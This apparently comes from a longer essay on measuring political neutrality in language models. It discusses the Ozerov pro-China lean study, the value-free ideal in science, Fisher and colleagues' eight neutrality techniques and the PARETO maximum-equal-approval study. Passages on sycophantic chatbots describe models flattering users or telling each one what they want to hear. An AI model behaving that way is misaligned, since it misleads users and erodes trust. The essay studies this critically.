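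*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) is an October 2026 study by Vals AI, a company that tests language models. It scored the "pro-China lean" of Chinese, American and other models from −1 to +1, using hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. An answer has this lean if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or supports government authority on a question of values. Stating this viewpoint openly is better than leaving readers to guess it, and it makes clear that zero is not a universal midpoint, since an official in Beijing would presumably put it elsewhere. The first criterion could also count an accurate answer as a lean, because some official positions are true.

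Chinese models can look quite different when measured against another baseline. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares models' answers with survey responses from Chinese and American people, and finds that even Chinese models answer more like Americans. This doesn't contradict Ozerov, because a model can share American views on personal morality and Beijing's view on Taiwan. But someone who wanted to call such a model pro-Chinese or pro-American could find evidence for either.

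Ozerov lets readers choose whether a refusal scores 0, scores +1 or is excluded. This choice can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose each model gets 100 questions and its final score is the average across its answers. Critical answers score −1, favourable ones +1 and mixed ones 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical answers | 30 | 20 |
| Favourable answers | 20 | 30 |
| Mixed answers | 10 | 50 |
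| Refusals | 40 | 0 |
| Score if refusals count as 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Score if refusals count as +1 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Score without refusals | −0.17 | +0.10 |

Counting refusals as +1 makes sense if a model refuses because of Chinese censorship rules, but not if it refuses political questions about every country. How refusals are scored probably matters for only a few models. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead.

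Even with the baseline and the refusal rule fixed, a model doesn't have a single score. Most of the models Ozerov tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English. Telling Chinese models they were working for a US company generally reduced their lean, and forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model's patterns of response vary with its role and instructions, so it has no single ideology to estimate.

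### Scales without a natural zero

The statistical objection is weaker than it first seems, because some useful scales have no natural zero. The Celsius scale sets zero at the freezing point of water by convention. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But the difference between 10°C and 20°C equals the difference between 20°C and 30°C, and the two differences are also equal in Fahrenheit.

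The same can hold for political lean. Let a and b be two models' positions on a left–right scale and z the neutral point. Their leans are a − z and b − z, and the difference between them is

(a − z) − (b − z) = a − b.

Comparing two models on the same scale does not require a neutral point. Two testers who disagree about where the centre is can still agree that one model is 0.3 points to the left of another.

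*Cross-Model Audit* uses a scale of this kind. Two grader models judge answers to 828 politically sensitive prompts about six countries, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the pairwise comparisons into ratings. A competitor with rating a beats one with rating b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so a lead of 1 point means winning about 73% of comparisons, whether the ratings are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. The researchers shift the ratings for each country so that they add up to zero, and no model or language serves as the reference. Zero is the average of the competitors' ratings, so if every model moved the same distance in one direction, the ratings wouldn't change.

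A government agency usually wants to know which model is less biased, and differences alone may not show this. Suppose model A is at −0.4 and model B is at −0.1. If the neutral point is 0, A is more biased. If it is −0.3, B is more biased, because B is 0.2 away and A is only 0.1 away. The two testers can agree on the less biased model if both models are on the same side of every neutral point that either tester takes seriously. For example, if all of those points are to the right of −0.1, A is more biased than B on every one. Some pairs of models may meet this condition now, but fewer will as developers move their models toward the middle, because more of the disputed neutral points will then lie between the models.

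Comparing two models also requires an agreed axis. "Left" covers taxes, abortion, crime and other topics, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that a single model could be left of strong Democrats on one topic and right of strong Republicans on another. Many of the 43 models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions cancelled out. Suppose model A scores −4 on economic questions and +2 on crime, while model B scores −1 and −2. If both topics count equally, A averages −1 and B averages −1.5, so B is further left. If economic questions count double, A averages −2 and B about −1.3, so A is further left.

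One solution is to derive the axis from how politicians vote. Political scientists can do this by looking at who votes with whom, without deciding for themselves what counts as left. Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills that had come before Congress since 2007 and compared their votes with those of 1,327 legislators. This axis is a reasonable choice for a US agency, but it reflects American party conflict, so a German agency would need another one. It is also unaffected by disputes that never reach a vote in Congress.

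Quiz scores also depend on how the answers are spaced. Törnberg and Schimmel scored answers as −2, −1, +1 and +2, which makes the step from "disagree" to "agree" twice as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Other spacings would be just as defensible, and they could reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Quizzes are therefore better evidence that one model is well to the left of another than that the gap between them is exactly 0.3 points.

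### Vague, ambiguous or incoherent

"Tall" is vague. Nobody can say at exactly what height a person becomes tall, but everyone agrees that a two-metre person is tall, and height can be measured. "The biggest city in the United States" is ambiguous, since New York has the most people and Sitka, Alaska, covers the most land. "The largest whole number" is incoherent, because no number could fit the description.

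Neutrality is partly vague. A chatbot that writes speeches for only one party clearly isn't treating the parties equally, but if it writes for both, it is unclear how much worse one speech can be before the treatment is unequal. Testers can deal with this vagueness by reporting the size of the difference or setting a cut-off. Most of the problems with baselines and with aim, treatment and effect come from ambiguity instead, which testers can deal with by saying which quantity they mean.

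Incoherence arises when someone demands several kinds of neutrality at once. In the town with the bypass, no answer could both give the two sides equal space and leave the vote unchanged. Dai and Xiao call metrics of the same concept inconsistent when no model can satisfy them together except in trivial cases. They deny that such conflicts make a concept meaningless. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they point out that no single feature is common to all games, though chess and soccer both have rules, and chess and tag both have winners and losers. They recommend keeping all the conflicting metrics. This is a good answer to the charge that talk of neutrality is empty, but the metrics still measure different things and can't sensibly be added into one total.

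Iwasa objects instead that neutrality has no neutral justification, because anyone who defends it has to appeal to a contested value. Patten accepts that neutrality rests on other values but sees no contradiction in this. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Its reason would be self-interested, but it would still be neutral. Similarly, a company may want neutral answers because it hopes to sell to both parties, and that doesn't make their neutrality any harder to measure.

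The reason for wanting neutrality can help settle what to measure. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* argues that the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must reflect the deeper values behind the demand for neutrality. An election regulator who worries that chatbots will sway votes should measure effects on voters. A citizen who complains that a public service helps political opponents more readily is concerned with how the service treats people. One of the White House order's objections to ideology in models is that it distorts accuracy, which is a reason to count a model's factual errors rather than place the model between the two parties.

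## The case for pursuing neutrality without reaching it

Someone can accept that no model will ever be neutral and still think developers should aim for neutrality. No country expects to eliminate road deaths, but engineers who treat every death as preventable may well build safer roads than engineers who aim for a tolerable number. Some philosophers defend the value-free ideal in a similar way, and a group of computer scientists and political scientists has extended the idea to language models.

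### Why defenders want value-free advice

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2018 that W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights campaigner, defended value-free science even though he wanted research to serve social reform. On Bright's reading, as Matthew Brown summarises it in *For Values in Science*, the public will stop trusting and supporting scientists if they don't appear to follow this ideal, and their research will then no longer help anyone achieve a social goal. A reformer therefore has a reason to keep the wish for reform out of the assessment of evidence.

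Defenders also argue that experts should inform policy decisions but leave them to citizens. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, argue that policy in a democracy should reflect the values of citizens in general, not those of a few experts. If economists' dislike of taxes affects their estimate of a carbon tax's effects, legislators who rely on that estimate give those economists more say than other citizens, probably without knowing it. A chatbot's developer could gain the same kind of influence over the chatbot's users.

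Brown discusses a version of this argument that Greg Lusk set out in 2021. Its first premise is that no set of moral or political values should have undue influence on coercive political decisions. Its second is that values have undue influence when they enter the evidence for a decision. Lusk rejects the second premise because some influence may be legitimate. For example, if a law gives priority to protecting children and a toxicologist therefore accepts weaker evidence of harm, the toxicologist is applying the legislators' values. The argument is therefore most convincing against values that citizens haven't endorsed or can't see.

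The evidence about trust is less favourable to the defenders. Menon and Stegenga acknowledge that the link between trust and value-freedom is empirical and may not hold everywhere. Van Bouwel, in *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality*, cites experiments in which scientists who disclosed their values did not seem less trustworthy. But people might react differently if they discovered that an adviser who claimed to be neutral had taken sides.

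Van Bouwel was replying to van den Berg and Jeong, who argued in 2022 that critics of value neutrality rely on it themselves. Feminist researchers showed that sexist assumptions had distorted parts of science. According to van den Berg and Jeong, calling that science partial presupposes impartiality as the norm, and critics who reject the norm can't explain why their own claims are more valid than the ones they attack. Some critics have answered that members of subordinated groups understand society better than others, but van den Berg and Jeong consider that untenable. They also regard value neutrality as democratic, since methods such as random sampling and replication apply the same rules to everyone.

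Van Bouwel answers that "partial" can also mean incomplete. Geneticists, neurobiologists and social scientists all study aggression, and each group answers questions that the others can't. A critic can point out what one approach misses and add another without supposing that anyone could produce a single impartial account. This reply seems right about omissions. Someone can notice that a chatbot's summary of rent control leaves out landlords without having a definition of neutrality. Van den Berg and Jeong have a better case if the complaint is that the summary gives landlords too little weight, because "too little" implies a right amount.

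### Menon and Stegenga's argument

Menon and Stegenga grant that science can't be free of values and that a value-free science might not even be desirable. They argue that scientists should still act as if science *should be* value-free. They reject acting as if it already *is*, because this hides whatever values are present, and they think trust based on a false picture of science isn't worth having. A company that advertises its chatbot as neutral is doing roughly what they reject. It would be closer to what they recommend if it published the slants it had found and kept trying to remove them.

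They also propose a way to count the influence of values. A "bifurcation point" is a step between evidence and conclusion at which two sets of values that people actually hold would lead to incompatible conclusions. In the minimum wage example, the choice between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 was a bifurcation point. Two economists who report different poverty rates have not reached a bifurcation point if they make clear that they are measuring different things.

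The argument has six premises:

1. Other things being equal, fewer bifurcation points are better, because they make science more reliable, more democratic and more deserving of trust.
2. Scientists can remove some of them.
3. Removing them costs money, can be unethical, and can make conclusions less useful, so going all the way may not be worth it.
4. Scientists should want to reach the "minimal value state", which has the fewest bifurcation points that these limits allow.
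5. Nobody can recognise that state in advance, and it changes as methods improve, so scientists can't aim at it directly.
6. Scientists do know what it means to get closer to value-freedom, and by trying to reach it within the limits they will arrive at the minimal value state.

Menon and Stegenga conclude that scientists should act as if science should be value-free.

The minimum wage example illustrates the second premise. New studies might raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, and then both models would assert the claim. Both models could also report "about 60%", as Jeffrey and Betz would advise. The third premise explains why scientists sometimes have to stop collecting evidence. During an epidemic, for instance, a longer trial might settle a dispute about a drug, but patients might die waiting for the drug.

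Menon and Stegenga illustrate the last two premises with a story about buried treasure. A traveller in a featureless desert knows that the treasure lies at the reachable point closest to a giant red rock. The rock is covered in snakes, and nobody can cross the crevasse around it. The traveller can't see where the treasure is and doesn't want to reach the rock, but walking toward it is still the best way to find the treasure.

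Some critics of the ideal recommend that scientists simply try to minimise the influence of values. Menon and Stegenga reply that there is no fixed minimum to aim at. Before the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced random assignment into experiments, researchers could hardly conceive of some of the biases it prevents. They concede that one could still describe the process as minimising within limits, so the difference may be mostly one of attitude. It could matter when progress stalls, because a developer who thinks a model has reached the minimum has no reason to look for new methods.

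### Objections to aiming at the ideal

Brown objects that the advice defeats itself. Scientists can't know in advance whether the benefits of reducing the influence of values will outweigh the drawbacks in a given case, so they have to make value judgements throughout their work to follow the advice. Menon and Stegenga answer that these judgements limit what scientists can do before they draw conclusions, but don't change what follows from a fixed body of evidence. Before seeing any data, two groups could disagree about how much hedging a policymaker will tolerate.

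This distinction is workable for language models. A developer could decide, for openly stated reasons, that answers should be short and only lightly hedged, and then try to keep politics from affecting anything else. But the distinction wouldn't solve the problem of thresholds. Menon and Stegenga say that a dispute about how much evidence a conclusion needs can't count as one of these prior limits. Brown concludes that they have described a way to manage values in science, and that this amounts to giving up the ideal.

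Brown also disputes Menon and Stegenga's evidence that values make science less reliable. One of their examples is Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics partly because it seemed inconsistent with Soviet principles, with disastrous results for agriculture. Brown blames the Stalinist regime's repression of dissent more than the influence of values. Their other example is primatology before the 1970s, when male researchers misread the behaviour of female primates. Many feminist philosophers think the field improved because better values replaced worse ones. Menon and Stegenga respond to this kind of argument by saying that the new values helped expose a bias, which researchers could then remove. Both accounts fit the history, so the primatology case gives little reason to prefer either.

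Van Bouwel thinks pursuing the ideal does harm, because people who try to keep values out don't learn to handle the ones that remain. Mainstream economists, for example, can present their assumptions as neutral and dismiss Marxist, feminist and Austrian economists as political, which lets them avoid answering those economists' criticisms. This is a good objection to claiming neutrality, but it applies less well to Menon and Stegenga, who want scientists to expose hidden values to remove them.

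A more serious problem for the sixth premise is that moving closer to an ideal in one respect can make the whole worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best. Suppose a chatbot learned from text that over-represents studies finding no job losses from minimum wages, and this moves its answers 3 points to the left on some scale. Its developer has also told it to mention employers' concerns whenever it discusses wages, which moves them 2 points to the right, so overall they lean 1 point to the left. If the developer deletes the instruction because it is a political value judgement, the lean grows from 1 point to 3.

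Brown makes a related point with the slogan "values in, values out", which he bases on the work of Kathleen Okruhlik. If sexist assumptions shaped every hypothesis under consideration, even a perfectly neutral test would result in a sexist one being chosen. Likewise, a grader that chooses impartially between two slanted answers still chooses a slanted one.

Menon and Stegenga allow for part of this problem. They accept that how close researchers get may depend on the order of their steps, and they imagine a community with enough time to try every order. A developer with a release date doesn't have that time. In the desert, a traveller who only ever walks toward the rock could get stuck at a bend in the crevasse, while the treasure lies further along the edge. Developers could check the overall slant after every change, but they would need an agreed measure of slant, which doesn't exist.

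### Several ideals with one name

Some of this disagreement comes from the term "value-free". Elliott argues that it refers to a family of ideals that differ in what counts as a value, whose values scientists should exclude, and which parts of science should be free of them.

Robert Hudson argued that giving up the ideal of value-free science would let bias corrupt science, and Douglas and Elliott replied that values and biases are different things. Elliott now suspects that the two sides meant different things by "values". Hudson may have counted any psychological influence as a value, including a reluctance to accept disruptive theories, while Douglas usually means beliefs about what is desirable. Like Hudson, Douglas and Elliott want to keep biases out of science, so they accept one version of the ideal and reject another.

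Whose values to exclude is an especially relevant question for AI companies. Marion Boulicault proposes an "idiosyncrasy-free ideal", under which scientists keep only their own peculiarities out of their decisions. Douglas's formulation excludes everyone's social and ethical values. Suppose a developer asks users how much evidence a model should need before it asserts a political claim, and adopts the median answer. This follows Boulicault's ideal but violates Douglas's formulation. By Menon and Stegenga's standard, the poll doesn't remove the bifurcation point, because users with different thresholds would still want different answers.

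The versions also cover different parts of science. Menon and Stegenga want to keep social values out of only the step from evidence to conclusion, while the chemist Michael Polanyi may have wanted to keep them out of the choice of basic research questions too. A developer who followed Polanyi's version would have to consider which topics a chatbot brings up, as well as what it says about them.

Brown replies that these are disagreements about how to specify one ideal, and that anyone who lets social values influence how they assess evidence has rejected that ideal. Whether or not Brown is right, a benchmark would have to specify which version it uses, because the developer's poll counts as progress under one version and a violation under another.

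### Eight approximations for language models

Fisher and colleagues think neutrality is worth approximating in language models even though it can't be reached, partly because approximating it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. They rely on Raz's remark that neutrality comes in degrees, which is plausible once someone has fixed a baseline. If neutrality in a war means sending both sides equal amounts of grain, a country that sends 100 tonnes to one side and 90 to the other is more neutral than one that sends 100 and 10.

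They propose eight techniques at three levels.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Users may be confused, or may read an answer into it |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable |
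| Single answer | Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels the bias | The answer may still sway people |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats different users, and comparable topics, alike | Answers ignore what individual users want |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own bias | Users may become more set in their views |
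| Whole system | System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | The model stays biased |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Users may get contradictory answers or misinformation |

If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a model that practises avoidance might reply that schools teach children aged 5 to 18. Under uniform neutrality, a user who wants to register to vote gets equally good help in a liberal state and a conservative one. Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back without judging them. For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a model's leanings on several scales. Reasonable pluralism is close to what other researchers call Overton pluralism.

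Neutrality through diversity relies on a marketplace of ideas, in which people can compare biased sources. Fisher and colleagues formally define this neutrality as variance in the models' answers above some threshold. But variance measures only how spread out the answers are. Three models at −3, −2 and −1 on a left–right scale have the same variance as three at −1, 0 and +1, although the first group has no right-leaning model.

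### How ten models behaved

Fisher and colleagues tested ten models for the four techniques that apply to single answers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers used a decision tree to choose the desired response for each type of question, and describe these choices as subjective. The table shows how often four of the models gave the desired response on six of the seven question types.

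| Questions | Desired response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote | Plain answer | 89% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Universal rights | Plain answer | 65% | 8% | 65% | 21% |
| Harmful requests | Refusal | 100% | 93% | 70% | 17% |
| Political opinions | Several viewpoints | 99% | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| Conspiracy theories, asked in good faith | Several viewpoints | 82% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
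| Conspiracy theories, asked in bad faith | Refusal or avoidance | 0% | 18% | 0% | 76% |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4o came closest to the responses they wanted and that Claude was the most cautious. R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 21% of its answers about political opinions, compared with 8% for Llama and less than 1% for GPT-4o and Claude. None of the ten models ever refused a bad-faith question about a conspiracy theory, such as how much longer "they" can keep it secret.

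Several of these figures are weak evidence. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. When two people checked 15 answers of each type, they agreed with it 75% of the time on average, but only half the time on universal rights. The conspiracy percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so each seems to come from just 17 answers.

Stanford HAI summarises the results as showing more political bias overall in open-source models, which holds for political opinions but not for universal rights. On political opinions, the five open models took an unacknowledged side in an average of 8.4% of answers, against 1.9% for the five closed ones. On universal rights, the averages were 4.6% for the open models and 7.1% for the closed ones.

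The desired responses are also open to dispute. Claude scored only 8% on universal rights, mainly because it presented several viewpoints on statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which US federal law doesn't guarantee private-sector workers, and presenting more than one view of that is hardly evasive. The test measures how well the models followed the researchers' decision tree rather than how close their answers came to neutrality.

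### What "closer to neutral" requires

A tester needs some way to order models' answers to say that one model is closer to neutral than another. For science, Menon and Stegenga can count bifurcation points. This measure is crude because it gives a dispute about whether a drug kills people the same weight as a dispute about whether it causes headaches.

Fisher and colleagues suggest judging closeness to neutrality by fairness, which they define as the impartial treatment of all viewpoints. But in their comparison of eight techniques, output transparency, system transparency and reflective neutrality fail on fairness. A warning label can help users allow for a bias, but by this standard it doesn't bring the model closer to neutral. The comparison marks the other five techniques only as passing, so it doesn't show whether refusing is more neutral than presenting several viewpoints.

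The techniques can also rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose a liberal at −2 and a conservative at +2 on a left–right scale both ask whether their state should raise its petrol tax. Uniform neutrality requires the two answers to differ as little as possible, while reflective neutrality requires each answer to be as close as possible to the user's own position.

| | Answer to the liberal | Answer to the conservative | Gap between the answers | Average distance from the user |
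|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model B | −1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model C | −2 | +2 | 4 | 0 |

A is the most neutral model and C the least under uniform neutrality, but reflective neutrality reverses the order. If a developer replaced A with B, the developer could truthfully report that the new model was closer to neutral, and a critic could truthfully report that it was farther from it. Adding the two measures together doesn't settle which model is most neutral. A has the lowest total if they count equally, but C does if distance from the user counts three times as much as the gap.

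In the story of the red rock, the traveller has a single rock to walk toward. Developers of language models could aim for several kinds of neutrality, and moving toward one can mean moving away from another. They would have to choose one before they could follow Menon and Stegenga's advice.

Some comparisons don't depend on which kind of neutrality a developer pursues. Suppose a fourth model contradicts every user, answering the liberal at +2 and the conservative at −2. The gap between its answers is 4 and its average distance from the user is also 4, so A and B are more neutral by either measure. A developer who replaced it with A or B could claim progress.

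## The case for measuring approval across opposing groups

Since neutrality can mean several things, developers could let people who disagree about an issue judge the answers. An answer about gun control would then count as neutral if people who want stricter laws and people who oppose them rated it equally highly. Testers would measure readers' judgements, so they wouldn't have to decide where the political centre lies or which arguments a fair answer must contain.

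### Perceived slant

Perceived slant, the side that human readers say an answer favours, is the simplest judgement to collect. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans to compare the anonymous answers. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

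*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which was too small to distinguish from neutral. A model from Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning.

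The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and a Google model set out strong arguments for and against the death penalty. Readers saw less slant in these answers, particularly if they were Republicans, and trusted them more.

Hall (2025), in *AI’s Political Architecture*, reports on a second round with models released by late summer 2025, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers slanted toward either party. This may be partly circular, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people viewed sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree with their users, as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Hall, a paid adviser to Meta, also found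 that language models' ratings of slant often differ from human readers' ratings. That is a problem for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, which rely on grader models.

Perceived slant depends on the reader's ideology and on the topic, so Westwood called neutrality "a moving target", the Hoover Institution reported. Neutrality is also an incomplete goal for developers, because a model could achieve it by refusing every question.

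### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) require an answer to be equally acceptable to both sides and as acceptable as possible to both. Let s₁ and s₂ be two opposing groups' approval of an answer, each between 0 and 1. One answer dominates another if at least one group approves of it more and neither approves of it less. The Pareto frontier is the set of answers that no other answer dominates, so switching between them can raise one group's approval only by lowering the other's.

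Maximum equal approval is the point on this frontier where s₁ = s₂. If testers have tried only a few answers and none has s₁ = s₂, they choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|. The table shows three possible answers to a question about gun control.

| Answer | Approval from group 1 | Approval from group 2 | Difference | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
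| B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No, because B dominates it |

B wins. The gap in approval between the groups is smaller for C, but both groups prefer B to C. A stays on the frontier because no other answer gets as much approval from group 1, but group 2's approval of it is far lower.

The frontier can contain at most one point where both groups approve equally. If one answer scored 0.60 with both groups and another scored 0.65 with both, the second would dominate the first, so the first would not be on the frontier. Such a point must exist if the frontier is continuous and includes some answers that group 1 rates higher and some that group 2 rates higher, because the difference between their ratings has to pass through zero somewhere in between. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be roughly continuous because a writer can reword an answer in many small ways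 that each shift approval slightly. The point is a unique pair of scores but not necessarily a unique answer, since two very different texts could both score 0.65 with each group and would count as equally neutral under the definition.

When testers have only a few answers, the way they measure balance can change which one wins. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with group 1 and 0.62 with group 2, and another scores 0.75 and 0.61. Both are on the frontier. A rule that minimises the difference between the scores would choose the first, while a rule that maximises the lower score would choose the second. The second seems better, because it pleases group 1 much more and group 2 only slightly less. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data, as well as one based on ratios, and found little change in which answers won.

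### Why approval should be equal

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley, first proposed maximum equal approval in an essay. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) rejects the suggestion that a neutral model should never change anyone's vote. Developers could train such a model, but it would have to withhold good arguments from anyone those arguments might persuade. Maximum equal approval lets an answer change readers' minds as long as both sides accept how it presents the issue. In Rawls's terms, it is a kind of neutrality of effect, but the relevant effect is on readers' approval of the answer, not on their votes.

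Stray took the idea partly from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute will accept as accurate accounts of their views, even if the parties still disagree with one another. Professional mediators work in a similar way. Stray quotes one who describes being "multi-partial", which means favouring everyone equally instead of no one.

The 2026 paper appeals to John Stuart Mill's argument that people should engage with opposing views in "their most plausible and persuasive form". It also draws on Rawls's argument that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society, so that they can't favor themselves.

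Mill's argument supports giving both sides' best case, but it doesn't imply that they should approve equally. Rawls's argument comes closer to implying this. People who didn't know which side of the abortion debate they would be on would have reason to protect the less satisfied side, and maximum equal approval makes the lower approval score as high as possible. But these people would also have reason to want a true answer, which readers' approval may not guarantee.

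The argument from mediation fits the measure best. Stray and colleagues think neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides, and they would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that rival groups trust separately. They want enough widely used models to be neutral, but not every model. They acknowledge that a mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes succeed without being neutral.

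### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. They chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue, they sorted participants into two sides by their answers to a question from opinion polls, so someone could be on the conservative side about guns and the liberal side about unions.

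They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ten for each issue, ranging from strongly in favour of the policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every prompt in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote three other answers to each prompt: an argument for the policy, an argument against it, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

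Each of the 7,434 participants read four answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated seven statements about each answer. The researchers released the 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. Google, whose Gemini was one of the models tested, partly funded the work.

The main results use agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The table shows the average scores for people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, how often each type of answer was on the frontier, and how often it came closest to maximum equal approval.

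| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% of issues | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
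| GPT 5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers did best, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Each side's approval was 0.06 points lower, or about 8%, for a balanced answer than for an argument for its own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

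Four of the five models' default answers were more popular with liberals, by 0.12 points for GPT and 0.06 for Claude. Grok had almost no lean on average, but only because its liberal lean on some issues, such as abortion, offset its conservative lean on others, such as deportation. It was on the frontier for just one issue in 20, so its answers resemble answer C in the gun control example. A benchmark that measured only the average lean would have ranked Grok first among the default answers.

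Answers to charged prompts received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially for default answers. Political quizzes would miss this weakness because they mostly use carefully worded statements.

The abstract's phrase "high rates of approval" overstates these results. A score of 0.60 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved. It could mean that 40% agreed with the statement and 60% neither agreed nor disagreed, or that 80% agreed and 20% strongly disagreed. Average scores for either side rarely exceeded 0.70, which is below the 0.75 for plain agreement. The results do show that people who disagree about a policy can rate the same answer similarly, and somewhat favourably.

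The study is also less precise than the definition, which applies to a single prompt. About 19 people rated each answer, perhaps nine or ten from each side. That is too few to find the best answer to one prompt, so the researchers combined the ten prompts on each issue.

### Flattery and tone

People may approve of an answer because it is pleasant rather than fair. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. On a separate test in which a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. Yet users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly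 higher than the ordinary one.

Stray and colleagues' partial answer is that both sides judge the same text. An answer that flatters gun owners loses approval from people who want stricter laws. The study's frontier also helps identify a model that tells each user what they want to hear. Based on the study's averages, a model that gave the conservative argument for half of the prompts and the liberal argument for the other half would get approval of about 0.605 from conservatives and 0.615 from liberals. These rates are nearly equal, but balanced answers get higher approval from both groups, at 0.68 and 0.69.

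A pleasant tone can appeal to both sides, though. The researchers used a language model to classify participants' written comments. Where participants liked a balanced answer, 88% of their comments praised its respectful, neutral tone and 66% praised its balance. Only 13% mentioned accuracy and 3% mentioned evidence. This is unsurprising, since people seldom check sources in a survey, but it suggests that a polite answer with weak arguments could do well. The researchers removed bold type and other formatting so that these wouldn't affect approval, but they didn't vary the tone. They could test its effect by comparing ratings of the same arguments written in a warm and a cool style.

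The wording of the survey statement seems to matter less. Participants who agreed that an answer was fair, included their view or summarised the issue well also tended to approve of it, and the balanced answer did well on all three measures. Moving from a one-sided to a balanced answer lost far less support on some statements than on others. For example, it reduced agreement that "This AI response is fair" by no more than 2% on average.

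### Who is surveyed, and on which side

A side's average approval depends on who belongs to that side. Suppose moderate opponents of a carbon tax rate an answer 0.70 and firm opponents rate it 0.40. If 60% of the opponents surveyed are moderates, their average is 0.58, but if 80% are, it is 0.64. If supporters rate the answer 0.61, it appears to favour supporters in the first survey and opponents in the second.

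Stray and colleagues recruited volunteers from Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas of 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. They found that age, sex, ethnicity and employment made little difference to approval. That is reassuring, but the strongest partisans on each side may still have been more or less common in the survey than in the country.

The question used to divide people into sides also matters. On student debt, the study's standard question is about cancelling $10,000 for each borrower, but the positions that participants chose between don't mention an amount. Someone who supports $10,000 of relief but opposes cancelling everything could reasonably have chosen either position.

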